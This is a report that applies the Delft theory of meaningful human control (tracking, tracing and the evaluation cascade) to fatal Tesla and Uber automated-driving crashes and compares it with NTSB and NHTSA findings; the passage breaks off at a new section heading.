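# Judging human control after fatal automated driving crashes: tracking and tracing compared with the investigators' findings

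## Human control, automation levels and crash investigation

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, opened investigations between 2016 and 2019 into four fatal crashes of cars that software was steering. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S hit the trailer of a truck crossing its path, and the Tesla's driver died. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Five days later, in Mountain View, California, a Tesla Model X steered into a highway barrier and its driver died. On 1 March 2019, in Delray Beach, Florida, the driver of a Tesla Model 3 died when the car hit a truck crossing its path.

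Each of these cars had a person behind the wheel whose job was to watch the road. The NTSB published findings on these people, the companies and the design of the automation. Over roughly the same years, a group of philosophers, psychologists and engineers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands developed a theory of what it takes for people to stay in control of, and answerable for, a machine they are not operating themselves. They call this condition meaningful human control and test for it with two requirements, tracking and tracing. It is not obvious that this test, applied to the four crashes, would reach the same findings as the investigators, because they started from vehicle data, phone records and company documents, while the theory started from the debate about free will.

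### Levels of driving automation

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that most regulators and researchers use, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, partial driving automation, the system both steers and controls the speed, but it recognises only some of what can happen on a road, so the driver must watch for the rest and supervise throughout. From Level 3 upwards, the standard uses the term "automated driving system" for hardware and software that can perform the entire driving task. A Level 3 system may still prompt a person to take over, and that person must be ready to respond. A Level 4 system handles its own failures, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder, so the person inside is a passenger.

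Every system from Level 1 to Level 4 also has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads and conditions its maker designed it for. Level 3 and 4 systems monitor the limits of that domain and do not engage outside them. The standard does not require as much of Level 2 systems, so a driver may be able to switch on partial automation on a road it was not designed for.

The levels describe roles, regardless of how well anyone performs them, so a driver who stops looking at the road still has the role of driver. A test cannot establish a system's level, because the manufacturer assigns it according to what the finished product is meant to do. A prototype intended for Level 4 therefore counts as Level 4 even while a test driver has to supervise it.

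The Teslas and the Uber vehicle belong to different categories of automation, although the people in their driving seats had much the same task. In its report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB treats Tesla's Autopilot as driver assistance and warns that such product names can add to public confusion about what a car can do. Uber's system drove a mapped loop of 11.2 miles by itself, changing lanes, overtaking and stopping at traffic lights, and the investigators put its intended automation level at 4. Autopilot always depends on the driver's attention, whereas Uber's vehicle had a safety operator because the system was unfinished and everyone involved could expect it to fail at times.

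The two also have different relationships with the company. A safety operator has an employer who selects, trains and can supervise her, whereas a Tesla owner is not employed to watch the road. The operator's job is slowly becoming a recognised trade. In July 2026, SAE International issued *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026), which covers a skill endorsement for such test drivers.

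The standard's account of these roles deliberately omits the word "control". SAE International discourages saying who "has control" because the word has too many technical, legal and popular meanings, and because describing a driver as lacking control might wrongly suggest the loss of all human authority. In this report, operational control means only the moment-to-moment steering, braking and accelerating, whether by a person or by software. The Delft theory is about the wider human authority that can remain after operational control has passed to a machine.

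### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the British non-governmental organisation Article 36 with making the idea central to that debate. The principle is that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. The principle won wide support, but neither policy-makers nor engineers had a detailed theory of what it meant.

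Part of the worry was about responsibility gaps, situations in which harm occurs and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the problem in 2004 for machines that learn, because their makers cannot fully predict what the machines will do. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) separates four versions of the problem. There may be no one to blame, no one who can explain the system's behaviour to other people, no public official who can account for it in a public forum, or no one able to carry out their duties towards the system. The last version concerns preventing harm and is the closest to a safety agency's concerns.

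In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply the missing theory of such control. They argue that human presence is not enough, because a person can be "in the loop" and only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. Even someone with the power to affect events may lack the psychological capacity to respond in the circumstances, or may not accurately understand what the system can do. They had weapons operators in mind, but the description also fits a driver supervising partial automation rather well.

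Their positive account draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of moral responsibility, which rests on guidance control. A person has guidance control over an action if the mechanism that produced it is at least moderately responsive to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees good reason to go out and help someone in the street, but cannot, fails the first condition, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin toss their own method and cannot shift responsibility to it.

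The theory is compatibilist, which means that people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have ordinary causes. It is useful for machines because it bases responsibility on the right kind of mechanism, which can include devices. If responsibility required an uncaused power of choice, handing a decision to a device might end responsibility altogether. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore extend the theory from one person's mind to a whole system of operators, interfaces and machines. Responsiveness to reasons becomes tracking and ownership becomes tracing, and meaningful human control requires both.

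Tracking requires that a system "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven model this responsiveness on Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, which depends on what would happen if the facts were different. They illustrate it with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost without error, but did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. The classifier would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, which shows that a run of good results does not establish tracking.

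A car with adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. It slows if a van in front slows and keeps its speed if the van does. The driver wants a gap to avoid hitting the van, and the car's behaviour varies as that reason requires, so tracking holds. Suppose the same car enters roadworks, and its lane-keeping function follows an old painted line towards a row of cones while the driver is looking away from the road. Tracking fails because the driver, the road authority and the traffic code all supply reasons to follow the temporary lane, but the car follows the old line. Tracking would have held if the driver had been watching and had steered back in time, because the system under test includes the driver.

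Tracing requires that at least one person involved in the design or use of the system understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and what its use may cause, and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. The name comes from an older idea about drunk drivers. A driver may be too drunk at the moment of a crash to count as responsible, but the responsibility traces back to an earlier choice to drink and then drive. If somebody had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead. When the car is automated, it may trace back beyond the driver to an engineer, a manager or an inspector.

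A commuter satisfies tracing if she knows that her cruise control ignores stationary vehicles, knows that she would be responsible for a collision, and brakes for every queue herself. Tracing fails when a man rents a car with lane-keeping and accepts responsibility for it but assumes it will stop at red lights. The engineers know it will not, but they regard the driver as responsible, so no single person meets both demands. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split in the military case, between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who accept responsibility for it but overrate it, and they conclude that a responsibility gap results.

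Whether tracing holds depends largely on how we read "in a position to understand". The man with the rental car could have read the manual, and SAE International expects manufacturers to explain a system's limits in places such as the owner's manual. On a strict reading, he was therefore in a position to understand, and tracing holds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven lean against this reading. They give designers a duty not to make it unduly difficult for users to find out what a system will let them do, and they want psychological evidence that drivers are in practice able and motivated to play their assigned role. They do not say how much evidence would be enough.

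The theory separates control from steering, so a vehicle can be under meaningful human control even when no one is driving it. A vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still meet this standard if planners gave it its own lane. Meaningful human control also doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war satisfies both conditions and is still culpable.

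The theory does not specify whose reasons count, which Santoni de Sio and colleagues regard as a decision for society. Two people could therefore agree on every fact of a crash and still disagree about tracking if one considered only the driver's wish to get home and the other also considered the pedestrian's safety. In the theory, tracking and tracing are both matters of degree, which later allowed the Delft group to score them.

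### What the NTSB concludes, and what it leaves alone

The NTSB was established in 1967. Under a 1974 act of Congress, it investigates transport accidents, determines their probable causes and recommends ways to prevent future ones. Its investigators can issue subpoenas and have first access to wreckage and witnesses. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), they may also admit a manufacturer as a party to the investigation so that its engineers can help. The manufacturer's representatives may not hold legal positions or act for claimants or insurers. Other federal agencies have no part in determining the probable cause.

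In the Tempe report, for example, 19 findings follow the facts and analysis. Some rule out causes such as fatigue or a mechanical defect. Others are hypothetical, such as the finding that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact. Several cover changes Uber made after the crash. The report then gives the probable cause, the formal statement of why the crash happened. In Tempe, this was the safety operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because of her phone. Contributing factors follow, including Uber's poor management of risk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

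The report ends with six recommendations, addressed to those who can act on them. The NTSB addressed one to the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which it had not named among the causes, and none to the operator, whom it had named first.

The NTSB does not assign blame in its investigations. Section 831.4 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations describes them as fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties, not meant to determine "the rights, liabilities, or blame of any person or entity". A separate statute forbids using any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident.

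When the NTSB includes an operator's inattention in the probable cause and her employer's safety culture among the contributing factors, it is explaining the crash to help prevent another, not dividing fault between them. Readers can easily mistake such a finding for a verdict. Tracing concerns a question outside the NTSB's task, which is whether anyone was fit to answer for what the vehicle might do. Santoni de Sio and colleagues also stop short of a verdict, saying that their theory does not cover how much responsibility comes with a given degree of control.

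The tracking and tracing test and the investigations address different questions about the same events, so they can reach different conclusions without contradicting each other. Investigators may find that a driver's inattention was the probable cause of a crash even if only the manufacturer understood the car's limits. For the four crashes, agreement can mean only that the test and the investigators identify the same failings in the same people, companies and designs.

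## How tracking and tracing are scored after a crash

Applying tracking and tracing to a crash requires judging how far each condition was met. The Delft group has published two tools for this. The proximity scale helps in judging tracking by ordering the reasons a vehicle might respond to, and the evaluation cascade turns judgements about people into a score for tracing. Santoni de Sio and colleagues expected the cascade's typical users to be policy makers and engineers. Crash analysts can also use both tools, but they first have to settle some points that the Delft group left open.

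### The proximity scale

Suppose a car turns right at a junction. The driver intended to turn there and planned to be home by seven. The law also bars traffic from going straight on, because the city wants fewer cars outside a school. All of these reasons explain the turn, and the proximity scale orders them by how directly they explain it.

The nearest reasons are intentions, such as the intention to steer or brake now. Plans come next, then norms such as traffic laws, and finally values, such as a society's view of how much risk is acceptable. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) uses the same four classes. The far, or distal, reasons are usually more general and affect the car through nearer ones. For example, a speed limit slows a car only if a driver chooses to obey it or an engineer has programmed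 the car to obey it.

The scale places people and institutions alongside their reasons. Drivers typically have intentions and plans, governments and regulators set norms, and society at large holds values. *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving* (Calvert and Mecacci, 2020) breaks tracking down into these agents, from the driver to society as a whole, and their reasons. People other than the driver can therefore be among those whose reasons a car should follow.

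The order of the scale is not a ranking of importance. If a driver presses the accelerator to overtake when the car is already at the speed limit, the car can follow either the driver's intention or the legal norm. The scale makes this conflict easy to see but does not determine which one the car should follow.

After a crash, an analyst can use the scale to ask three questions: whose reasons mattered, what those reasons were, and whether the system's behaviour varied with them. The analyst can answer the first two by going along the scale and listing the candidates. The third is the actual test, which the classifier that detected snow instead of wolves would have failed.

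The third question is about what would have happened if the reasons had been different, and the outcome of a single crash is weak evidence for that. Verhagen and colleagues discussed the measurement of human control with five experts, one of whom pointed out that a person in control can still make an error, and that a good outcome does not prove that the person was in control. Investigators often have other evidence, such as logs of earlier trips, design documents and tests of similar cars. If a car took a bend at the same speed and on the same path as on every earlier trip, when the road was empty, it did not respond to the person standing there this time.

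The meaning of "reasons" is also disputed. Verhagen and colleagues report an objection that the scale deals with motivating reasons, which are states of mind such as wanting or intending something, whereas responsibility depends on normative reasons, the facts that count for or against an action. The difference matters when a driver is watching a film. He has no intention to brake, so a car that drives on does not conflict with his intentions, but the person in the road is still a reason to brake.

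A defender of the scale can answer that the driver also planned to arrive without hurting anyone, and that the car failed to track this more distal reason. This only partly convinces me, because it would not work for a driver who did not care whether anyone was hurt.

It is safer to score a crash by stating each reason as a fact, such as the presence of a person in the car's path, and then asking whether the system responded to that fact.

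The critic also argues that such facts are the same for everyone, so tracking cannot identify who is responsible and tracing alone should decide responsibility. That may well be right about responsibility, but tracking would still show which dangers a system failed to respond to, which is closer to the purpose of a safety investigation.

### The evaluation cascade

Delft researchers devised the evaluation cascade in 2019. It scores the people involved with a vehicle on four aspects of tracing:

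- A: operational control, meaning how far someone or something is actually driving the vehicle.
- B: human involvement, meaning how far a person takes part in the system's operation.
- C: the person's ability to understand and use the system.
- D: the person's ability to understand their own moral responsibility for the system.

A and B are preliminary, because there is no control to assess if nothing is operating the vehicle, and no human control if no human is involved. C and D correspond to the two requirements of the tracing condition.

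Each score is on a six-point Likert scale, the kind questionnaires use to record how strongly people agree with a statement. The scale runs from 0 to 5, since Santoni de Sio and colleagues give results out of 5 and Verhagen and colleagues include scores of 0 in their examples.

The analyst then combines the scores in two steps. The first is to take, for each aspect, the highest score that any agent achieved. The second is to go through the aspects from A to D and, at each one, keep the lower of that aspect's highest score and the result carried over from the aspect before. The result at D is the final score for tracing. If s(i, k) is the score of agent i on aspect k, the whole procedure reduces to one line:

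final score = minimum over aspects k of [ maximum over agents i of s(i, k) ]

Taking the maximum reflects the idea that one fully capable person may be enough to secure an aspect. Taking the minimum reflects the idea that the aspects depend on one another, so a strong sense of responsibility cannot make up for not knowing what the car does.

The score on aspect A can come from the software. Verhagen and colleagues, in their version for robots, score the human and the machine separately on operational control and use the higher score. A car that software drives competently therefore gets a high score on A even if the person inside does nothing. This fits a theory that separates control from steering.

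Santoni de Sio and colleagues report one numerical result, for a dual-mode vehicle, which a person can drive by hand or leave to the automation. It scored 5 on A, 4 on B, 2 on C and 2 on D, for a final score of 2 out of 5. It was fairly easy to establish who or what was driving. The final score was low because people had a poor grasp of how the system works in practice and of their own responsibility for it. The scoring was a demonstration on a type of vehicle and did not involve a crash.

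Carrying results forward also hides information. If C lowers the result to 2, the result at D cannot exceed 2, even if somebody scored 5 on that aspect. The five experts agreed that this makes the individual scores more useful than the final one. Verhagen and colleagues give the example of two robot operators. One is overloaded with information and ends with results of 3, 3, 0 and 0, and the other is inexperienced and ends with 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded operator has the lower final score, but the full set of scores might show that her only problem is interacting with the robot, which could be easier to fix than the other operator's several weaknesses.

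### When different people hold the pieces

The cascade can also produce a final score that no one person would receive individually. In a hypothetical case, a safety operator takes her responsibility seriously but doesn't understand the system well, while an engineer understands it thoroughly but feels little responsibility for it.

| | A | B | C | D | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
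| Engineer | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Highest of the two | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The final score is 3, although neither woman's own lowest score is above 2, because the rule combines the engineer's knowledge with the operator's sense of responsibility. The final score is the lowest of the highest scores, so it can never be below any one person's lowest score. Adding a person to the list can raise the final score but never reduce it, so a company could improve its result by hiring an expert whom nobody consults.

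The wording of the tracing condition does not support this, because it places the required qualities in the same person. Santoni de Sio and colleagues require at least one agent who has "both sufficient technical expertise and moral awareness". Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, likewise ask that at least one relevant person have both moral and technical understanding. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* describes suitable controllers as capable, knowledgeable and aware of their role.

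The man from the previous section who rented a car with lane-keeping shows the problem. He would score 1 on C, because he thought the car would stop at red lights, and 5 on D. The engineers, who left the responsibility to him, would score 5 on C and 1 on D. The highest score on each aspect is then 5, so the case gets full marks under the cascade, even though Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this split creates a responsibility gap.

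Pooling has some justification, since nobody at a car company understands every part of a car, and Calvert and Mecacci speak of "one or more" human agents. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves write about different people along a chain, each with their own tasks. But they want each person to be capable of those tasks and aware of their responsibility, which is a stricter standard than the cascade's. Real cooperation would also raise the individual scores. If the engineer explains the system's limits to the operator, the operator's own score on C goes up. The pooled figure adds credit for knowledge that never reached the person who needed it.

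Taking each person's lowest score across all four aspects would be too harsh, however. The engineer's lowest score is her 1 on operational control, and she gets it because driving is not her job. Responsibility can still trace back to her. A fairer figure takes the lower of C and D for each person, picks the person with the best result, and then caps it at the highest scores for A and B:

single-person score = minimum of [ highest A, highest B, maximum over agents i of min(s(i, C), s(i, D)) ]

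In the example, the lower of the C and D scores is 2 for both the operator and the engineer, so the single-person score is 2, while the pooled score is 3. The single-person score adapts the Delft rule and fits the wording of the condition better. The pooled score is still worth keeping beside it. A high pooled score with a low single-person score means that the necessary understanding existed, but no one person had all of it. If both scores are low, perhaps the understanding was missing altogether.

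### How settled these methods are

Simeon Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft who helped develop these tools, has since tried to organise the various ways of applying the theory. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reviews work in defence, automated driving and healthcare, compares five related concepts and derives nine principles. These include tracking and tracing, looking at the whole system (the machine, its user, designers, trainers, regulators and society), and using the theory to evaluate existing systems as well as to design new ones.

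Another principle is redundancy, or built-in safeguards, which Calvert notes was missing from the theory and which the cascade also lacks. A company can remove a backup from a vehicle without changing anyone's understanding or sense of responsibility, so all four scores can stay the same. The loss would have to be counted under tracking, as a danger the system no longer responds to.

Calvert is cautious about measuring human control. Research on evaluating it, with or without numbers, is still under way, and the numerical work appears to be very specific to each field. Tracking is harder to measure than tracing because someone has to define and validate the relevant reasons for each system. He offers his framework as guidance and warns against following it blindly.

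Attempts to put numbers on tracking support his view. Calvert and Mecacci built a mathematical model of an automated vehicle overtaking a cyclist on a city street. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe the model as balancing safety against arriving on time. They acknowledge that it needed assumptions where evidence was lacking, and that some influences, such as society's changing values, could not be turned into equations. This is workable for designing a vehicle, because the designer can choose the assumptions and test different ones. It would be much less convincing as a measurement of a real crash. When Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) assessed real crashes in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, they gave yes-or-no verdicts.

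Tracing has no accepted pass mark either. The experts Verhagen and colleagues consulted thought designers should aim for the highest score they can reach, and one argued that a threshold would automate a decision that the score should only inform. They still considered the cascade valuable, and none knew a better way to quantify tracing. They gave these views in a single discussion of about an hour and a half, and all had published on meaningful human control, so the discussion reflects informed opinion within the field but does not validate the method. In a proposition attached to the Delft dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana predicts that we will never hear anyone call a system fully under meaningful human control.

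### A common scoring sheet

The following sections use the same scoring sheet for every crash. The scores are illustrations that apply the Delft rule to facts from the investigations. Neither the Delft group nor the NTSB issued them.

To score tracking, the assessor lists the relevant reasons, identifies whose they are, and grades each one as met, partly met or unmet. A reason is met if the behaviour of the whole system, people included, varied with it as it should have, even if a crash still followed. It is partly met if something in the system responded, but too late, too weakly or only in some of the relevant conditions. It is unmet if nothing in the system responded. Three grades are about as many as the evidence from a single crash can support. Each reason needs its own grade because a car can follow its driver's route perfectly while failing to respond to a person in its path.

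The tracing half gives each agent a low and a high score on each aspect, and each pair must be based on a fact from the investigation. The low score counts only what the person demonstrably did, understood or accepted. The high score also counts what was available to them, such as a warning in a manual. The range between the two reflects the unresolved question of what it takes to be "in a position to understand" a system. If the investigation contains nothing on an aspect, the range is 0 to 5.

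The scores have to be ranges in any case, because the driver died in three of the four crashes. For a living operator, Verhagen and colleagues propose pausing a simulation at random moments to ask what the robot is doing, and counting how often the operator steps in when it matters. Investigators of a fatal crash have to infer the same things from vehicle data, training records and what the driver told other people. Two analysts might also infer different scores from the same evidence.

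A few more rules keep the sheets comparable:

- The agents are the people or roles that the investigation covers, such as the driver or the managers of a test programme. Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, similarly identify the parts of the driving system and the chain of control before asking whether control is traceable. Software receives a score on A only.
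- The score on C is the lower of two things, understanding the system and being able to act on that understanding in time. Verhagen and colleagues divide the aspect in the same way.
- A signed form or a company policy is evidence about D and does nothing for C. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system, and paperwork can assign the first without supplying the others.
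- All scores describe the situation at the time of the crash. Improvements made afterwards are what Calvert calls distal updating, meaning deliberate changes by designers, regulators or others at a distance from the vehicle, and they do not count.

The analyst calculates the pooled and single-person scores twice, once from all the low scores and once from all the high ones. Neither figure can fall when an individual score rises, so the two results for each figure are the lowest and highest values consistent with the evidence.

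An invented crash shows how the sheet is used. An automated shuttle bus runs into a load sticking out from a parked lorry. An attendant on board presses the stop button too late. An engineer had written in a test memo that the sensors miss overhanging objects, but the attendant's training left this out.

Under tracking, the passengers' plan to travel along the route is met, because the shuttle followed the route and stopped where they asked. The road authority's speed limit is also met. The safety of the people on board is only partly met, because the attendant responded but could not prevent the collision.

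| Agent | A | B | C | D | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 5 | – | – | – | Drove the entire route |
| Attendant | 1–2 | 4–5 | 1–2 | 3–4 | Could only stop the bus; never told about overhanging loads; signed for emergency stops |
| Engineer | 0 | 2–3 | 5 | 1–3 | Wrote the memo; left its use to the bus company |

The highest low scores are 5, 4, 5 and 3, giving a pooled score of 3. The highest high scores are 5, 5, 5 and 4, giving 4. The pooled range of 3 to 4 looks fairly high. For the single-person score, the lower of C and D is 1 for both the attendant and the engineer on the low scores. On the high scores, it is 2 for the attendant and 3 for the engineer. The single-person score therefore ranges from 1 to 3, with most of the uncertainty coming from the engineer. If an interview showed that she had accepted enough responsibility to score 3 on D, the single-person score would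 be 3 however little the attendant knew.

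## The Delft analysis of three crashes

Calvert and colleagues' yes-or-no verdicts, published in 2020, cover three crashes. Two are the Tesla's collision with a truck near Williston, Florida, in 2016 and the Uber test vehicle's collision with a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018. In the third, which was much less serious, a Tesla hit a parked, empty police car in Laguna Beach, California, on 29 May 2018, and the Tesla's driver had minor injuries. Calvert and colleagues treated the three as a sample of the partly automated cars then on the road, rather than trying to explain each crash. They argued that such cars have a gap in control because their makers give drivers a task that people cannot reliably do.

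### The evidence

For the Florida crash, the Delft group used the owner's manual and a summary by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The wording they quote also appears in NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the report that closed the agency's inquiry. For Tempe, they used the NTSB's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a four-page document that the agency issued during its investigation and said it might correct. The NTSB published its final report in 2019, shortly before the article appeared, but the article does not use it. No official report on Laguna Beach existed, so the group relied on police statements in the press.

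Condensed, their table of evidence looks like this:

| | Florida, 2016 | Tempe, 2018 | Laguna Beach, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | No warning or braking; worked as designed | Detected the pedestrian 6 seconds before impact; emergency braking disabled | Unknown |
| Driver's state | Unknown | Distracted | Unknown |
| Driver's action | None detected | Braked less than a second before impact | Unknown |
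| Probable cause | Sensors did not detect the truck | Disabled emergency braking and an inattentive driver | Possibly unclear road markings, "not confirmed!" |

The authors add that they did not know how well the drivers understood their cars, or the details of how the companies had designed them. This leaves little to analyse in the Laguna Beach crash except the collision. The last row gives the authors' own reading of the causes, since the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause for Tempe.

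Some of the entries do not match the sources. According to the preliminary report on Tempe, the operator took hold of the steering wheel less than a second before impact and braked only afterward. The report also describes video of her glancing down several times, but she told investigators that she had been watching the automation's display, which was part of her job. The NTSB's final finding about her phone supports the word "distracted", but the evidence available to the Delft group did not yet establish it.

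More importantly, Calvert and colleagues write that the car detected the pedestrian but dismissed her as an anomaly, a "false positive". The preliminary report does not mention any such dismissal. According to the report, the software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard. Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control to avoid erratic behaviour, and had not designed the system to alert the operator.

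The two accounts describe different failures of tracking. In the first, the software dismissed the pedestrian and so did not register the reason to brake. In the second, given in the preliminary report, the software registered the reason, but a company's decision prevented the car from acting on it. This second failure resembles that of Fischer and Ravizza's agoraphobic, except that it resulted from a decision and his phobia did not.

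For Florida, the article suggests that an impaired sensor caused problems, although its own table lists the system as having worked as designed. NHTSA found no defect. Automatic braking required the camera and the radar to agree, and Tesla had designed both mainly to prevent rear-end collisions. Unlike a broken sensor in one car, this design limit affected every car with the same system.

There is little official information about the Laguna Beach crash. The Weather Network's *Tesla in autopilot mode crashes into police car* (2018) reported that the evidence that Autopilot was on came, at first, from the driver. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists the crash among eleven and confirms that either Autopilot or Traffic Aware Cruise Control was engaged in each. Traffic Aware Cruise Control manages only speed, so the driver may have been steering. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First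 Responder Scenes* (2022) removed the crash from its set of collisions at emergency scenes because the police car had been parked out of traffic with no lights on. Neither NHTSA document explains why the Tesla hit the police car.

### The verdicts

Calvert and colleagues begin with operational control. They argue that software was steering and controlling the speed of all three cars, while the drivers sat at the wheel without influencing the cars' movement. They class all three vehicles as Level 2. Uber's car was a Level 4 prototype, and classing it as Level 2 treats its safety operator as an ordinary driver and makes it easy to overlook that she was an employee.

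The Delft argument on tracking takes one paragraph. A car about to hit a person or another vehicle should brake hard or swerve, for moral, social and legal reasons. None of the three cars did so adequately, so none followed these human reasons or was under meaningful human control.

The authors apply the tracing condition to the drivers first. To appreciate what a system can do, a driver needs both knowledge of it and the practical ability to use it properly. The authors doubt that the drivers had this ability, because none of them avoided the collision and because psychological research shows that people monitor automation badly, losing track of the situation and reacting slowly when they have little to do. The drivers should still have understood that others might hold them responsible, so they met the second half of the condition but not the first.

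The authors infer that designers, by contrast, understand the system's limits, because manufacturers state that their cars cannot handle every situation and need a watchful driver. But many companies have also used such statements to shield themselves from legal and moral consequences, so the authors conclude that designers have only a limited sense of their own responsibility. Tesla's public response to the Laguna Beach crash fits this description. According to CBS News' *Tesla In Autopilot Mode Crashes Into Police Car In Laguna Beach* (2018), the company said that Autopilot is not designed to avoid a collision and that it warns drivers not to rely on it entirely.

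The table of results covers an emergency in any car with a low level of automation, rather than each crash separately. The columns for the driver and the designers both have "no" for tracking and "no" for tracing, and a third column has "GAP!!!". Calvert and colleagues extend this result to Levels 1 to 3 in general. That seems too broad, since Level 1 includes ordinary adaptive cruise control, with which the driver still steers all the time.

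### How well the tracing verdict holds up

The verdict on tracing closely follows the wording of the condition, because no single person meets both demands. The same facts could still produce a fairly high pooled score in the evaluation cascade.

The half of the argument about drivers is better supported, and NHTSA's later work strengthens it. In 2022, the agency analysed sixteen crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. Where video was available, the scene would have been visible for an average of 8 seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact, although the cars had detected hands on the wheel. Nine of these eleven cars gave no alert about the driver's engagement before the final minute. NHTSA concluded that drivers may have complied with Tesla's monitoring system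 as designed without supervising the car effectively.

These figures cover only crashes, however, so they do not show how often drivers step in successfully. The research on monitoring shows that people tend to do it badly, which makes a driver's failure more understandable but does not establish what that driver knew or could have done. NHTSA calculated that the truck in the Florida crash should have been visible for at least seven seconds, long enough for an attentive driver to react.

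The half about designers is weaker. A company writes a disclaimer to limit its liability, and its engineers may feel differently about their responsibility. Calvert and colleagues cite no interviews or internal documents. Their argument also fits Tesla better than Uber, which had hired the operator to make up for the limits of an unfinished system. After ruling out the driver, they consider only the people who designed and built the automation, though they add that in Europe the authorities that approve vehicles might also count. They leave out the managers who ran Uber's test programme, whose handling of risk the NTSB later named among the contributing factors.

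The table also records a plain "no" where the text is less definite. The text describes the drivers' knowledge as "unclear" and their ability as "highly doubtful", and says that designers meet the conditions to a very limited extent, if at all.

### Whether a crash proves failed tracking

If a lack of suitable braking is enough to show that tracking failed, nearly every crash of this type will count as a tracking failure, because a car that drives into a visible truck has almost by definition not braked suitably. The verdict then adds little to the fact that the car crashed. Yet Calvert and colleagues also write that an accident "does not have to indicate a loss of control", and that human drivers might not have prevented these crashes either.

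The two positions are compatible if the argument depends on the car's failure to respond, whether or not it crashed. Suppose a child runs out from behind a van and a car brakes as hard as it can but still hits her. The car responded to the reason to stop, so tracking can hold despite the crash.

A single missing response is harder to interpret. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, control depends on how a mechanism would respond across a reasonable range of circumstances. A woman driving an ordinary car looks down at the radio and hits a cyclist. She did not respond to the cyclist, but she was capable of it and would have done so on most days, which is a large part of why she is responsible. If one missed response meant a loss of control, careless drivers would never be in control of the crashes they cause, and the theory would excuse people it ought to hold responsible.

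A finding that tracking failed therefore needs evidence of how the system behaves more generally, and some exists for two of the three crashes. NHTSA tested a Tesla Model S and a comparable Mercedes on a track, and neither responded effectively to a target crossing its path. In Tempe, the automation could not make an emergency stop for anyone while it was in control. Both systems relied on the person in the driving seat to handle a whole class of dangers, so the verdict depends on how reliably that person would have stepped in. Research on monitoring supports the Delft group on this point. There is no comparable evidence for Laguna Beach, so "unknown" would have been a better verdict than "no".

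Likewise, a grade of "unmet" on the common scoring sheet does not prove that the system would have failed on another day.

The text and the table also contradict each other about the driver. According to the text, the cars "might in some sense have satisfied the tracking condition for the driver", but the table lists the condition as not satisfied. Both can be right if they refer to different reasons. The cars followed their drivers' plans by continuing along the road at the chosen speed, but did not respond to the danger ahead, which the drivers also had reason to avoid. The table cannot show this difference because it has only one cell for all of a person's reasons.

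The "no" for designers has the same problem. Uber's engineers wanted to prevent erratic braking, and the car behaved as that intention required. Presumably they also wanted it not to kill anyone, but by tracking the nearer reason on the proximity scale, the car failed to track this more general and distant one.

The article's position makes the most sense as a claim about a type of design, with the crashes as illustrations. The automation cannot handle everything it may meet, and the person who is supposed to take over cannot be relied on to do so. This gap exists on every trip, even those without a crash, and a crash can reveal it but does not create it. On this reading, the remark that accidents do not always indicate a loss of control is no longer awkward. The case then rests mainly on the research into monitoring, and the three crashes, one of them barely documented, add little to it.

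### Video games in moving cars

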